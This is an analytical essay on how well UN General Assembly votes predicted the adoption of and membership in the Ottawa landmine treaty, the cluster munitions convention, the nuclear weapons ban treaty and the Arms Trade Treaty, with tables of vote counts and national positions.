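The difference between 89 and 20 percent is large, even with only ten abstainers. But only eight of the thirty states that have never joined abstained. Seventeen voted yes: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Georgia, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Morocco, Myanmar, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uzbekistan. The other five, Iran, Laos, Libya, Micronesia and Vietnam, missed the plenary vote. Vietnam had told the committee that it was deliberately not voting because the draft took too little account of poor countries that rely on mines for defence.

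The votes that failed to predict who would join the treaty matter more than their number suggests. Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), has for years listed Russia, Pakistan, India, China and the United States as the largest holders of antipersonnel mines outside the treaty. Russia, Pakistan and China abstained in 1996, but India and the United States voted yes.

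Sponsoring the resolution predicted joining the treaty no better than voting for it did. Nine of the 84 original sponsors (11 percent) have never joined, the same proportion as among the yes voters. The delegate of France, itself a late sponsor, warned the committee that many states used mines and intended to continue, and that "some may even be among the sponsors of the draft resolution".

The United States fitted that description and had been open about it. In May 1996 President Bill Clinton had announced that his government would seek a worldwide ban but keep the option of using mines to defend South Korea. The US delegate told the First Committee that many of the sponsors would "continue to work through our respective security concerns". Pakistan's delegate pointed out that the memorandum accompanying the proposal mentioned an exception for self-defence. Anyone who read these statements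 would have doubted that the United States would join a binding ban, however it voted.

India was just as open, saying that it supported the goal of a total ban but wanted to reach it in phases. It would first ban the uses of mines that harm civilians, and leave their use in guarding borders for later. India described its yes vote as a sign that it wanted to take part in the negotiations, but it never promised to accept what the other countries decided.

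Eight other governments voted yes in committee while insisting that negotiators respect the needs of self-defence: Ecuador, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Myanmar, Oman, Singapore and Sri Lanka. Counting India, five of the nine have stayed out of the treaty, compared with about one in nine of all yes voters. Speeches of this kind were therefore informative, but they predicted any single state's decision little better than a coin toss.

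### The vote on Cuba's amendments

Another committee vote, on the morning of 13 November, divided the states more usefully. Cuba had proposed two additions to the draft, both about the right to self-defence. The United States argued that the UN Charter already protected this right and that the additions would shift the text from humanitarian to military concerns. The Netherlands then moved that the committee take no action on Cuba's proposals, which meant no state would have to vote against self-defence. The motion passed by 95 votes to 26, with 14 abstentions.

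Seven (7 percent) of the 95 states that supported the motion have never joined the treaty. Twenty-six states opposed it, though Bangladesh and Liberia said afterwards that they had meant to support it. Thirteen of the other 24 opponents have never joined. The opponents included Egypt, India, Iran and Saudi Arabia, all of which voted for the resolution itself later that morning. Voting yes had few consequences for them once the resolution was certain to pass, but in the vote on the motion they had to choose between the sponsors' text and a military exception.

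This vote also failed to predict the positions of the United States and Israel, which both backed the motion. Egypt, India and Vietnam said they opposed it because delegations should be free to vote on amendments, so some of the 26 were protesting about procedure. Anyone who searches old roll calls will usually find one that fits the outcome better than the main vote did, so the result is worth testing on other weapons before anyone relies on it.

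### Canada's deadline

Governments had first tried to deal with landmines in a forum that worked by consensus. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened its protocol on mines. Pakistan's delegate recalled that an earlier draft had included a complete ban, which negotiators dropped when they saw that it would prevent agreement. Mexico complained that the amended protocol prohibited only undetectable mines and allowed mines that destroy or disable themselves after a time.

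In October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited 50 states and 24 observers to a conference in Ottawa. At the end he asked governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes this as a risk that few ministers would have taken. According to a summary by Canada's Library of Parliament, the strategy was to work with campaign groups, assemble small and middle-sized states that already agreed with one another, and avoid the UN's consensus bodies.

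Axworthy issued his invitation five weeks before the First Committee voted. The preamble of the American draft welcomed the declaration adopted at the Ottawa conference and a follow-up meeting planned for Brussels in June 1997. As with the 1963 resolution on orbiting weapons, the most useful information was in a preamble that welcomed something already under way. Oman objected to the passage because it had not attended the conference and did not see why it should welcome the results.

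The votes did not indicate that states would leave the consensus forums. Australia, France, Nigeria and Turkey told the committee that the Conference on Disarmament was the right place to negotiate. Mexico wanted to negotiate anywhere else because of the Conference's mandate and procedures. The plenary reaffirmed without a vote that the Conference was the world's single multilateral negotiating forum on disarmament on the same day it adopted the landmine resolution, according to a United Nations press release (1996). A forecaster who relied on that statement would have predicted years of deadlock.

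In 1997 the Conference on Disarmament could not agree to negotiate on mines, while Canada and its partners kept to their timetable. Governments discussed an Austrian draft treaty in Vienna and Bonn. At the Brussels meeting in June, 97 states signed a declaration supporting a complete ban, but the United States did not. A government had to endorse the declaration to take a full part in the final negotiations, so the states that opposed a total ban largely excluded themselves. The 97 signatures predicted early membership better than the 155 votes had, because signing committed a government to a particular text and a date.

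The final conference met in Oslo in September under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States, which had decided in August to attend, asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the main obligations took effect. The other governments refused. Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any multilateral arms treaty before it.

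### What the speed cost

Pakistan had warned that a ban without certain key countries would be meaningless, and India had warned that an agreement among a few states might achieve little. They were right that such countries would stay out. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas are outside the treaty.

But the treaty achieved a good deal without them. Global Rift, drawing on Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have destroyed all their stockpiled mines, more than 55 million in total, and that 32 states parties have cleared every known minefield on their territory. For years even the main holdouts mostly avoided using mines. Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that helps people injured by mines, puts the number of victims at about 25,000 a year in the late 1990s and about 5,000 a year now. Landmine Monitor's latest count is higher, at least 6,929 people killed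 or injured in 2025, but it includes victims of other explosives left behind by war.

The faster route also may not have lost many members. China told the First Committee that it opposed a comprehensive ban, so a different venue would not have brought it in. The Conference on Disarmament has not completed a treaty since the early landmine debates, and a landmine treaty that Russia, China and Pakistan could accept would have had to permit mines along borders. The United States is the country most likely to have joined through a slower process, since it came to Oslo with specific demands. Even if negotiators had met them, the Senate might have refused to ratify the treaty, and an exception for Korea would have given every state with a dangerous border a reason to ask for one.

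### A treaty without a vote beforehand

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these fail to go off and later kill people, much as landmines do. In November 2006 the members of the CCW could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 states set a goal of concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008 in Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which entered into force in 2010.

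The General Assembly passed no resolution like 51/45 S to prepare for the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and began voting on the convention every year only in 2015. Anyone who forecast treaties from Assembly votes would therefore have missed this one, because there was no majority or list of abstainers to study. Both treaties had an organised campaign, a group of willing states, and a government that offered to host the talks and named a date. MAG, a charity that clears mines, says that the landmine treaty inspired the later one.

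Votes since then exaggerate support for the convention. In 2025 the Assembly adopted the annual resolution by 138 votes to 2, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *The UN General Assembly Adopted the 2025 Resolution*. Only about 110 states are parties to the convention, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

### Five withdrawals and a steady vote

Once the landmine treaty existed, the annual resolution went from calling for a treaty to calling on states to join it and carry it out. The United States, the sponsor in 1996, abstained in 1997, when the plenary vote was 142 in favor, none against, and 18 abstaining. By 2019 the vote was 169-0-18.

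Japan, Cambodia and Zambia drafted the 2025 version, according to Cambodianess' *Cambodia Co-Drafts UN Resolution Urging Global Action on Anti-Personnel Mines*. The United States and Israel asked for a vote on it, Reaching Critical Will reports. It passed 154-1-23 in committee and 159-1-19 in plenary, with only Russia voting against. Judged by the yes share in plenary alone, little changed between 1997 (89 percent), 2019 (90 percent) and 2025 (89 percent).

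The treaty lost members for the first time when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls the five departures the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has never joined the treaty, and Ukraine says that Russian forces have used antipersonnel mines extensively.

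All five departing states had voted yes in 1996, and Lithuania and Poland had been among the original sponsors. The five explained their votes to the First Committee in autumn 2025, but too late to serve as a warning. Their governments had announced their plans to leave in March and April and had since formally notified the UN.

Countries' positions on the Convention on Cluster Munitions were a better sign of who would leave the landmine treaty than the 1996 abstentions. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the convention. Lithuania had, but in 2024 it gave notice that it would leave. Its withdrawal took effect in March 2025, less than two weeks before it joined its neighbours in recommending an exit from the landmine treaty. A government that wants to keep one indiscriminate weapon for use against an invader may well want the other. But this is not a reliable rule, since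 Greece, Romania and Turkey also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty and none of them has left the landmine treaty.

In their 1996 speeches, the abstainers also described the conditions under which a state would want landmines, and those conditions later spread to states that had voted yes. China defended landmines as a weapon for countries with long borders and weaker forces, and Pakistan said it could not give them up while it had 1,500 miles of frontier to defend against a larger army. The five European governments made nearly the same argument in 2025. Of the fourteen countries that border Russia by land, only Norway, Belarus and Ukraine are still parties, and Ukraine says the treaty does not apply to it for now.

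Ukraine could not withdraw from the treaty while at war. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the fighting. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to use the mines. UN News (2025) reports that Landmine Monitor rejected Ukraine's argument and found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025. At their meeting that December, the parties affirmed that the treaty does not permit suspension. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* says that accepting the suspension would have "opened a back door" for governments to drop their obligations in wartime, when the rules matter most.

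Transcend Media Service's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* reports that 93 parties at the same meeting supported statements warning that the departures weakened the ban. That is a little over half of the membership. Far more states, 159, voted for the annual resolution that month, which suggests that many governments will endorse the treaty in general terms but hesitate to criticise those that leave.

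In November 2026, the ICBL's researchers said the treaty was facing its "greatest test" (CTV News, *Landmine ban treaty facing 'greatest test'*, 2026). The treaty had 162 parties by then, one more than after Poland's departure, because Lebanon had joined on 1 May 2026 during a conflict. Lebanon had voted yes in 1996, but in 1999 it cast the only vote against the annual resolution.

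## Why did the nuclear ban become a treaty when a more popular nuclear proposal did not?

Canada and its partners took the landmine talks outside the UN to escape the veto, but supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons found a forum without one inside the General Assembly. On 23 December 2016 the plenary voted 113-35-13 to hold a conference to negotiate the ban under rules that allowed voting, and the conference adopted a treaty 196 days later. On 23 December the plenary also voted 158-2-9 for a step towards a different treaty, which would end the production of fissile material for weapons. This more popular resolution asked 25 governments to discuss, by consensus, what a treaty might contain. Ten years later no such treaty exists.

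### The two counts

The UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), the official record of resolution 71/258, lists 113 yes votes, 35 noes, 13 abstentions and 32 absent states, a yes share of 70 percent. Resolution 71/259, on fissile material, received 158 yes votes, 2 noes and 9 abstentions, a yes share of 93 percent. Rauf gives this count in *Initiatives and multilateral treaties on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control*, taking it from the UN's press release on the meeting.

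Pakistan and Italy cast the two votes against the fissile material resolution, and Italy's was probably a mistake. Pakistan had cast the only no vote in committee. Italy belongs to NATO, whose members had all voted against the nuclear ban in committee except the Netherlands, which abstained. Yet Italy is recorded as voting for the ban in the plenary. A delegate who confused the two texts would have cast exactly these two votes. Albania and Estonia, two other NATO members that had opposed the ban in committee, are also recorded as voting for it in the plenary. None of the three has joined the treaty. Counting them as noes would lower the ban's yes share only from 70 to 68 percent, but anyone who uses the roll call to predict what a particular country will do should check it against the committee vote.

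The First Committee had voted on both texts on 27 October, along with many others on nuclear weapons. The table gives eight of its vote counts from that autumn, as reported by Rauf and in Reif's *Controversial Nuclear Ban Talks to Begin* (2016).

| Subject of the draft | What it mainly asked for | Committee vote | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying nuclear disarmament | An expert group | 177-0-7 | 96 percent |
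| Ending production of fissile material | An expert group, and talks in the Conference on Disarmament | 177-1-10 | 94 percent |
| United action on disarmament | Dialogue and practical steps | 167-4-17 | 89 percent |
| Humanitarian consequences | Preventing the spread and use of the weapons | 143-16-24 | 78 percent |
| Humanitarian pledge | Pursuing a further legal instrument | 135-33-14 | 74 percent |
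| Ethical imperatives | Accepting an ethical duty to disarm | 131-36-17 | 71 percent |
| Nuclear weapons ban | A negotiating conference in 2017 | 123-38-16 | 69 percent |
| Ban on using nuclear weapons | Talks in the Conference on Disarmament | 128-50-8 | 69 percent |

The only draft of the eight that led to a treaty is near the bottom of the list. The drafts at the top contained only modest demands, so few governments had a reason to object.

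### What the resolutions ordered

The operative paragraphs of the two resolutions differ in almost every respect that matters for a negotiation. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT* (2016) sets them out side by side.

| | Nuclear weapons ban (71/258) | Fissile material (71/259) |
|---|---|---|
| Key wording | The Assembly "decides to convene" a conference | The Assembly "requests" an expert group |
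| Task | "negotiate a legally binding instrument" | "consider and make recommendations" |
| Participants | All states | 25 states, chosen by region |
| Time | Four weeks between March and July 2017 | Two weeks in 2017 and two in 2018 |
| Decision rule | The Assembly's own rules, which allow voting | Consensus |
| Who could block | No single state | Any member of the group, and later any member of the Conference on Disarmament |

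Only resolution 71/258 was a negotiating mandate. It fixed the place, the dates and the rules, so the conference would open in New York on 27 March whether or not the opponents came. Thomas Hajnoczi, the ambassador to the UN in Geneva for Austria, which supported the resolution, told Reif in November 2016 that the work might take longer than the planned four weeks, but the negotiators finished on the last scheduled day.

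Resolution 71/259 also urged the Conference on Disarmament to start negotiating, as the Assembly had done many times before. The resolution's expert group could complete all its assigned work without bringing a treaty any closer, because the Conference still made decisions by consensus.

### How supporters of the ban got their mandate

The campaign for the ban began with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, bars its other members from having the weapons, and commits them all to pursue disarmament. Many governments thought that the five were not honouring that commitment. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what nuclear explosions do to people. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, 127 states endorsed a pledge to seek further steps. In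 October 2015 the First Committee voted 135-12-33 to set up a working group open to all states. None of the nuclear-armed states attended it.

Rauf describes four approaches that the group considered in Geneva in 2016. A comprehensive convention would prohibit nuclear weapons and set out how to destroy them and verify their destruction, but every state that had them would need to take part from the start. A framework agreement would state the main prohibitions and leave the details to later protocols. Most US allies wanted "building blocks", a series of smaller measures that would lead to a convention once arsenals were very small. A simple ban treaty would contain the prohibitions and leave elimination and verification for later, and no nuclear-armed state would have to join at the start.

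The ban treaty could therefore go ahead even if every nuclear-armed government objected, which was a large part of its appeal. Its supporters openly accepted that some states would not join at first. Hajnoczi told the First Committee that no comparable treaty had started with universal membership, and that this one could not be expected to either. Brazil's ambassador, Antonio de Aguiar Patriota, called the treaty part of a gradual process that would begin with "core prohibitions".

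Australia, which opposed the ban and relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, helped the ban's supporters at the last moment. On 19 August 2016 the working group was ready to accept a report noting that a majority supported talks in 2017. Australia then demanded a vote, and Guatemala responded with an amendment under which the group itself would recommend the talks. The majority passed the amendment, and the group adopted the stronger report by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions.

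The committee voted 135-12-33 in October 2015 to set up the working group, and 123-38-16 in October 2016 to start negotiations. The yes share fell from 75 to 69 percent and the number of noes more than tripled. Support fell because states were being asked to take a more serious step, as with landmines in 1996. A forecaster who tracked only the level of support would have thought the project was in trouble.

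American pressure produced some of the new no votes. *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif, 2016) reports that on 17 October the US mission to NATO circulated a paper urging allies to vote against the talks and "not to merely abstain". In it, the United States argued that a ban would be fundamentally at odds with NATO's policy of deterrence. The United States would probably not have lobbied this hard against a resolution it expected to have no effect, so its paper was better evidence that a treaty was coming than the size of the majority was.

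### Fissile material since 1993

A treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons once looked much more likely than a ban on nuclear weapons. No country can build a nuclear weapon without this material, so the treaty would limit how many the world could have. President Clinton proposed it to the General Assembly in September 1993. That December the Assembly adopted resolution 48/75 L without a vote, with India among the sponsors. The resolution recommended negotiations in "the most appropriate international forum". By 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had said that they no longer produced the material for weapons, so the treaty would have required little change from them.

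The forum was the Conference on Disarmament. In March 1995 its members accepted a mandate drafted by Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, for a treaty that would be "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable". Shannon secured agreement by leaving open whether the treaty would cover material that states already held. Any member could raise the question once negotiations began.

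A negotiating committee finally met for a few weeks in 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, but it achieved nothing. The dispute over space weapons, and then Pakistan's worry about India's larger stocks, kept negotiations from resuming. Shannon had left open the question of existing stocks, and Pakistan told the First Committee in 2016 that his mandate "does not guarantee the inclusion of existing stockpiles", according to Rauf.

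With the Conference stuck, the Assembly asked in 2012 for a group of 25 experts whose recommendations could, in the UN's words, "contribute to but not negotiate" a treaty. The group reported in 2015. Resolution 71/259 then created another group of 25, which Pakistan called a repeat of an unsuccessful approach. In 2018 that group recommended that the Conference begin negotiations without delay. In 2024 Japan launched a group of supportive governments that included the United States, Britain and France.

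In December 2025 the plenary voted for the fissile material resolution again, by 166-2-9, according to Reaching Critical Will. The yes share was 94 percent, almost the same as nine years earlier. Cuba was among the states that had abstained in committee, and its delegate called a treaty that banned only production insufficient, according to a UN transcript.

The majority had more than enough votes to call its own conference on fissile material, just as supporters of the nuclear ban called theirs. But nearly all states without nuclear weapons have already promised under the NPT not to make them and accept inspections of their nuclear material, so another promise from them would add little. A fissile material treaty would matter mainly for the nine nuclear-armed states, and four of those had already stopped production. Without Pakistan, India and China, its members would mostly be countries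 that were not producing fissile material for weapons.

The choice of forum explains only part of the difference between the two proposals. Governments kept the fissile material talks in a body with a veto because they wanted a treaty that the remaining producers would accept. Supporters of the ban wanted to declare the weapons illegal, which they could do among themselves. If the Assembly had called a fissile material conference for 2017, the conference would probably have produced a text, but it is much more doubtful that any country still producing the material would have joined.

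### India's proposal to ban nuclear use

India's annual resolution is a better comparison for the ban because its majority has been about the same size. Since 1982, India has asked the Assembly almost every year to support a convention against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2016) passed the plenary by 128-50-9 on 5 December 2016, less than three weeks before the vote on the ban. It received fifteen more yes votes than the ban, but its yes share was slightly lower, at 68 percent compared with 70 percent.

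The proposed ban on using nuclear weapons also had more support among the states that have them. In committee, China and India voted yes and Russia abstained, while the United States, Britain and France voted no. China and India have both pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so a ban on use would change less for them than for NATO, which has never made that pledge. The ban would also let every country keep its weapons.

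The two proposals had nearly equal majorities in the same month, so the size of the majority cannot explain why only one became a treaty. India's resolution asks the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate, and India has been content to leave its proposal in that forum, where any opponent can stop it. More than forty years of votes have not led to any negotiations there. Support for the resolution has slipped a little since the two votes. In the 2025 plenary vote, 116 countries voted yes, 50 voted no and 11 abstained, so 66 percent of the countries recorded were in favor.

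But the substance of India's proposal did become law for some countries. The 2017 ban treaty prohibits using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, as well as making or having them. More than seventy states have accepted the obligation India asked for, but India is not one of them. A researcher who scores this resolution chain as a failure will be right about the negotiations India requested but will miss that the ban treaty includes the prohibition India proposed.

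### How the nuclear-armed states voted on the ban

The nine states with nuclear weapons split on resolution 71/258. This surprised observers at the time, mainly because China did not join the other permanent members of the Security Council in voting no. The table gives the nine states' votes and their positions, some of which they did not state until 2017.

| State | Committee | Plenary | Position |
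|---|---|---|---|
| United States | no | no | A ban would not address the security problems behind the arsenals |
| Britain | no | no | A ban would distract from practical, verifiable steps |
| France | no | no | The same, in a joint statement with Britain and the United States |
| Russia | no | no | A hasty ban would "thrust the world into chaos and instability" |
| Israel | no | no | Does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
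| China | abstained | abstained | Disarmament should go step by step, through existing bodies |
| India | abstained | abstained | "Not convinced" that the talks could lead to comprehensive disarmament |
| Pakistan | abstained | abstained | The process did not take every state's security interests into account |
| North Korea | yes | absent | Tested nuclear weapons twice in 2016 |

All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations in 2017, and none has joined the treaty. The five that had voted no acted as their votes suggested they would. The three that had abstained did the same as those five, although in 2016 India had not yet said whether it would attend the talks. North Korea's yes vote was misleading. It had carried out its second nuclear test of the year seven weeks before the committee voted. It may have wanted to embarrass the United States, and it could be confident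 that no one would enforce a treaty against it.

North Korea voted yes in committee but did not vote in the plenary, though it is often counted simply as a yes. None of the eight nuclear-armed states that took part in the plenary vote supported the resolution.

The fissile material text won more support than the ban from the same nine governments. In committee the United States, Britain and France voted yes, and India almost certainly did too, since it neither voted against nor was among the ten abstainers. A forecaster who looked only at these governments' votes would still have wrongly picked the fissile material text to become a treaty. Their votes predicted well who would join the ban, but not whether it would be adopted, because the Assembly had set up negotiations that could go ahead without those governments.

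Their allies' positions were less settled. Hellmut Lagos, a Chilean diplomat, expected many countries that had abstained or voted no to consider attending the talks. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's foreign minister, said the day after the committee vote that Japan should take part even though it had voted no. Japan came to the opening only to explain why it would not participate. The Netherlands took part after pressure from its parliament, then cast the only vote against the finished text.

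### From adoption to the first review

The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The yes share was 98 percent, but only because nearly all the opponents did not attend. Seven months earlier, when most of them were present, it was 70 percent.

Under the treaty, members may not develop, test, produce or possess nuclear weapons, station them on their territory, or help anyone else do these things. A nuclear-armed state can join before or after it disarms. If it joins first, it must take its weapons out of operation at once and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them. The treaty leaves members to choose later which body will verify this. Members must also help people harmed by nuclear weapons and clean up contaminated land.

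More than fifty governments signed the treaty on 20 September 2017, the first day it was open for signature. Honduras delivered the fiftieth ratification in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. By September 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, according to Kawasaki's *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) puts the total of parties and signatories at 101 in November, just over half of the 197 states it counts.

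The Assembly votes every year on a resolution calling on the remaining states to join. In 2025 it passed by 121-44-12 in committee and 119-45-12 in plenary, a yes share of 68 percent. That share was slightly lower than in December 2016, although the treaty had gained 74 parties by then. The annual count is therefore a poor measure of whether the treaty is growing. It also overstates how many states accept the treaty's obligations, because at least 45 of the governments that voted yes in 2025 were not parties, though some had signed.

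The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). They agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The parties could agree on this language more easily because no government that relies on nuclear deterrence has joined the treaty.

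### A new norm, or a treaty without the weapons?

Supporters argue that the treaty will work gradually, by making nuclear weapons less acceptable. The NPT does not expressly outlaw the weapons for the five states it recognises as having them, and the new treaty is meant to close that gap. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor argues that each state that joins the treaty, or merely stops opposing it, adds to the pressure for disarmament. It counts 71 percent of the world's states as supporters, including all 54 in Africa.

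The Monitor also compares the treaty's growth with that of older agreements. About three and a half years after the treaty opened for signature, its membership fell behind that of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 ban on germ weapons. Since the pandemic it has added members at roughly the pace those two did at the same age, though its total is still lower. The comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because a count of members gives San Marino the same weight as the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain, all of which were parties to the NPT when it entered into force in 1970.

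Australia's ambassador, John Quinn, argued against a ban in 2016, saying it "would not rid us of one nuclear weapon", and so far he has been right. The Monitor itself reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing heavily in their arsenals, and that many of the 33 states under the protection of a nuclear-armed ally are becoming more involved in nuclear activities. The treaty's parties had all already renounced nuclear weapons as members of the NPT, so their main new obligations are not to host the weapons or help others with them, and to assist victims.

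The nuclear-armed states also feared that the treaty would weaken the NPT by letting governments choose between the two sets of rules. Parties to the ban reject this, and no state has left the NPT for the ban. The ban has also not become law for states outside it. The International Court of Justice gave weight to a similar kind of opposition in 1996, and that opposition persists, with 45 governments voting against the annual resolution in 2025.

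It is too early to reject the claim about a new norm, but such a norm should have first affected countries that were undecided or had no nuclear weapons on their soil. Sweden voted for the negotiations in 2016 and for the treaty in 2017, and Finland abstained on the negotiations. Neither joined the treaty, and both joined NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine. Fear of a nuclear-armed neighbour evidently influenced both countries more than the ban did.

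Australia has softened its opposition slightly. It led the resistance in 2016, but in 2022 it switched from voting against the annual resolution to abstaining. The Monitor now lists it as undecided, the only one of the 33 protected states not listed as opposed. Australia has not signed the treaty and still depends on American nuclear weapons.

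## What does it mean when a major power changes its vote?

Australia softened its vote on the nuclear ban treaty in 2022, a few months after a change of government. A switch like this may reflect a new view of the weapon, or only a new government. The votes on the Arms Trade Treaty help separate these explanations, because two major powers changed their votes on it and then acted very differently. The United States switched from no to yes and signed the treaty, but later disavowed it and now votes no again. China abstained at first and later joined the treaty.

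### Votes on arms sales, 2006 to 2013

The treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons, from warships to rifles, but does not ban any of them. A government that joins must control its arms exports and refuse any sale if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or other grave crimes. The capable states are therefore the big exporters, above all the United States, Russia and China. India matters mainly as one of the largest buyers.

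Seven countries, including Britain, Argentina and Kenya, drafted the first resolution in 2006. The table shows the plenary votes on it and on the four resolutions that followed, except that the national votes in the 2012 row are from the committee.

| Resolution | What it did | Plenary vote | Yes share | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61/89, December 2006 | Asked for views and set up an expert group | 153-1-24 | 86 percent | no | abstained | abstained |
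| 63/240, December 2008 | Set up a working group open to all states | 133-1-19 | 87 percent | no | abstained | abstained |
| 64/48, December 2009 | Called a negotiating conference for 2012 | 151-1-20 | 88 percent | yes | abstained | abstained |
| 67/234 A, December 2012 | Called a final conference for March 2013 | 133-0-17 | 89 percent | yes | abstained | yes |
| 67/234 B, April 2013 | Adopted the treaty | 154-3-23 | 86 percent | yes | abstained | abstained |

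India abstained in 2006, 2008 and 2009, and again when the Assembly adopted the treaty. The Assembly's low yes counts in 2008 and 2012 don't measure support, since both votes took place on Christmas Eve, when many delegates had gone home. The committee counts a few weeks earlier were 147-2-18 in 2008 and 157-0-18 in 2012.

In 2009 the United States, the largest arms exporter, switched its vote to yes and agreed to negotiate. But the yes share rose by only one point, and there was still one no vote, now from Zimbabwe.

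### The American condition

The administration of George W. Bush had argued that a treaty acceptable to everyone would set weaker standards than American law already did. In October 2009, nine months after Barack Obama took office, his secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, announced that the United States would support negotiations as long as the conference decided by consensus. She argued that consensus would bring in all the major exporters and prevent loopholes. It would also let the United States veto anything that might affect gun ownership at home.

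Oxfam and Amnesty International, which were campaigning for the treaty, urged governments to reject the consensus condition because it would let any single state hold up the talks. The sponsors accepted the condition, and resolution 64/48 provided for a four-week conference that would work "on the basis of consensus". They had enough votes to call a conference without the United States, but an arms sales treaty that left out the biggest seller would have been much less useful to them.

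The United States was the first to use the rule. On the last day of the conference, in July 2012, its delegation said it needed more time. Russia and several others agreed, and the conference ended without a treaty. The American presidential election was just over three months away, and 51 senators had written to Obama opposing the draft. On 7 November, the day after Obama won re-election, the First Committee voted to try again.

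The final conference also required consensus, a rule the United States had demanded to give itself a veto. On 28 March 2013, three of its adversaries, Iran, North Korea and Syria, used the rule to block the finished text. The sponsors had prepared for this. In Resolution 67/234 A, the General Assembly had asked the president of the conference to report back as soon as possible after 28 March, which gave the sponsors an early meeting at which to propose a vote. On 2 April the Assembly adopted the treaty, and the United States voted for it.

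By then American negotiators had obtained a text they could accept, including lighter rules for ammunition than for weapons, and they no longer needed the veto. Clinton's condition was therefore a better guide to what the United States would do in the talks than the yes vote that came with it. The condition meant that the United States would negotiate seriously and insist on control over the content, but not that it would join.

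The three large abstainers also explained their votes in April 2013. Russia complained that the treaty did not clearly ban sales to armed groups. India said that exporting states could use it to cancel contracts with importers without consequences. China objected to the Assembly adopting an arms treaty by vote after it had failed to win consensus. That objection was about procedure, so China could later drop it.

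### What the four governments did next

John Kerry, Clinton's successor, signed the treaty in September 2013. Ratification needs 67 votes in the US Senate. Ten days before the Assembly adopted the treaty, the Senate had voted 53-46 for a budget amendment opposing American membership. That vote was a better guide to whether the United States would join than any vote at the UN. Obama waited until December 2016 to send the treaty to the Senate, which never voted on it. In April 2019 President Donald Trump told a National Rifle Association convention that the United States would withdraw its signature, and in July his government notified the UN that it did not intend to join.

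China announced two months later that it would join, and did so in July 2020. The timing let it present itself as more committed to the UN than the United States. But its vote had changed well before that. The roll call in the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2014) shows that China was already voting yes on the annual resolution that encourages states to join. The table compares that roll call with two later ones, from the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2021) and *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

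| Vote on the annual resolution | Count | Yes share | United States | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014, plenary | 154-0-29 | 84 percent | yes | yes | abstained | abstained |
| December 2021, plenary | 162-0-24 | 87 percent | yes | yes | abstained | abstained |
| November 2025, committee | 148-1-24 | 86 percent | no | yes | abstained | abstained |

Russia and India have stayed out of the treaty, as nearly two decades of abstentions suggested they would. The American votes predicted membership poorly throughout. President Joe Biden's government voted yes in 2021, supporting a call to join the treaty, but never withdrew the 2019 letter in which the United States had formally told the UN it would not join.

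Smaller states also switched in ways the totals don't show. There were 24 abstentions in both 2021 and 2025, but only 17 states abstained both times. By 2025, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Fiji, Israel, Kenya, Kuwait and Sudan had moved from yes to abstaining. Of the seven states that abstained only in 2021, Bolivia, Ecuador, Equatorial Guinea and Eritrea voted yes in 2025, and Armenia, Syria and Venezuela did not vote. Kenya had helped draft the first resolution in 2006 but has never joined the treaty.

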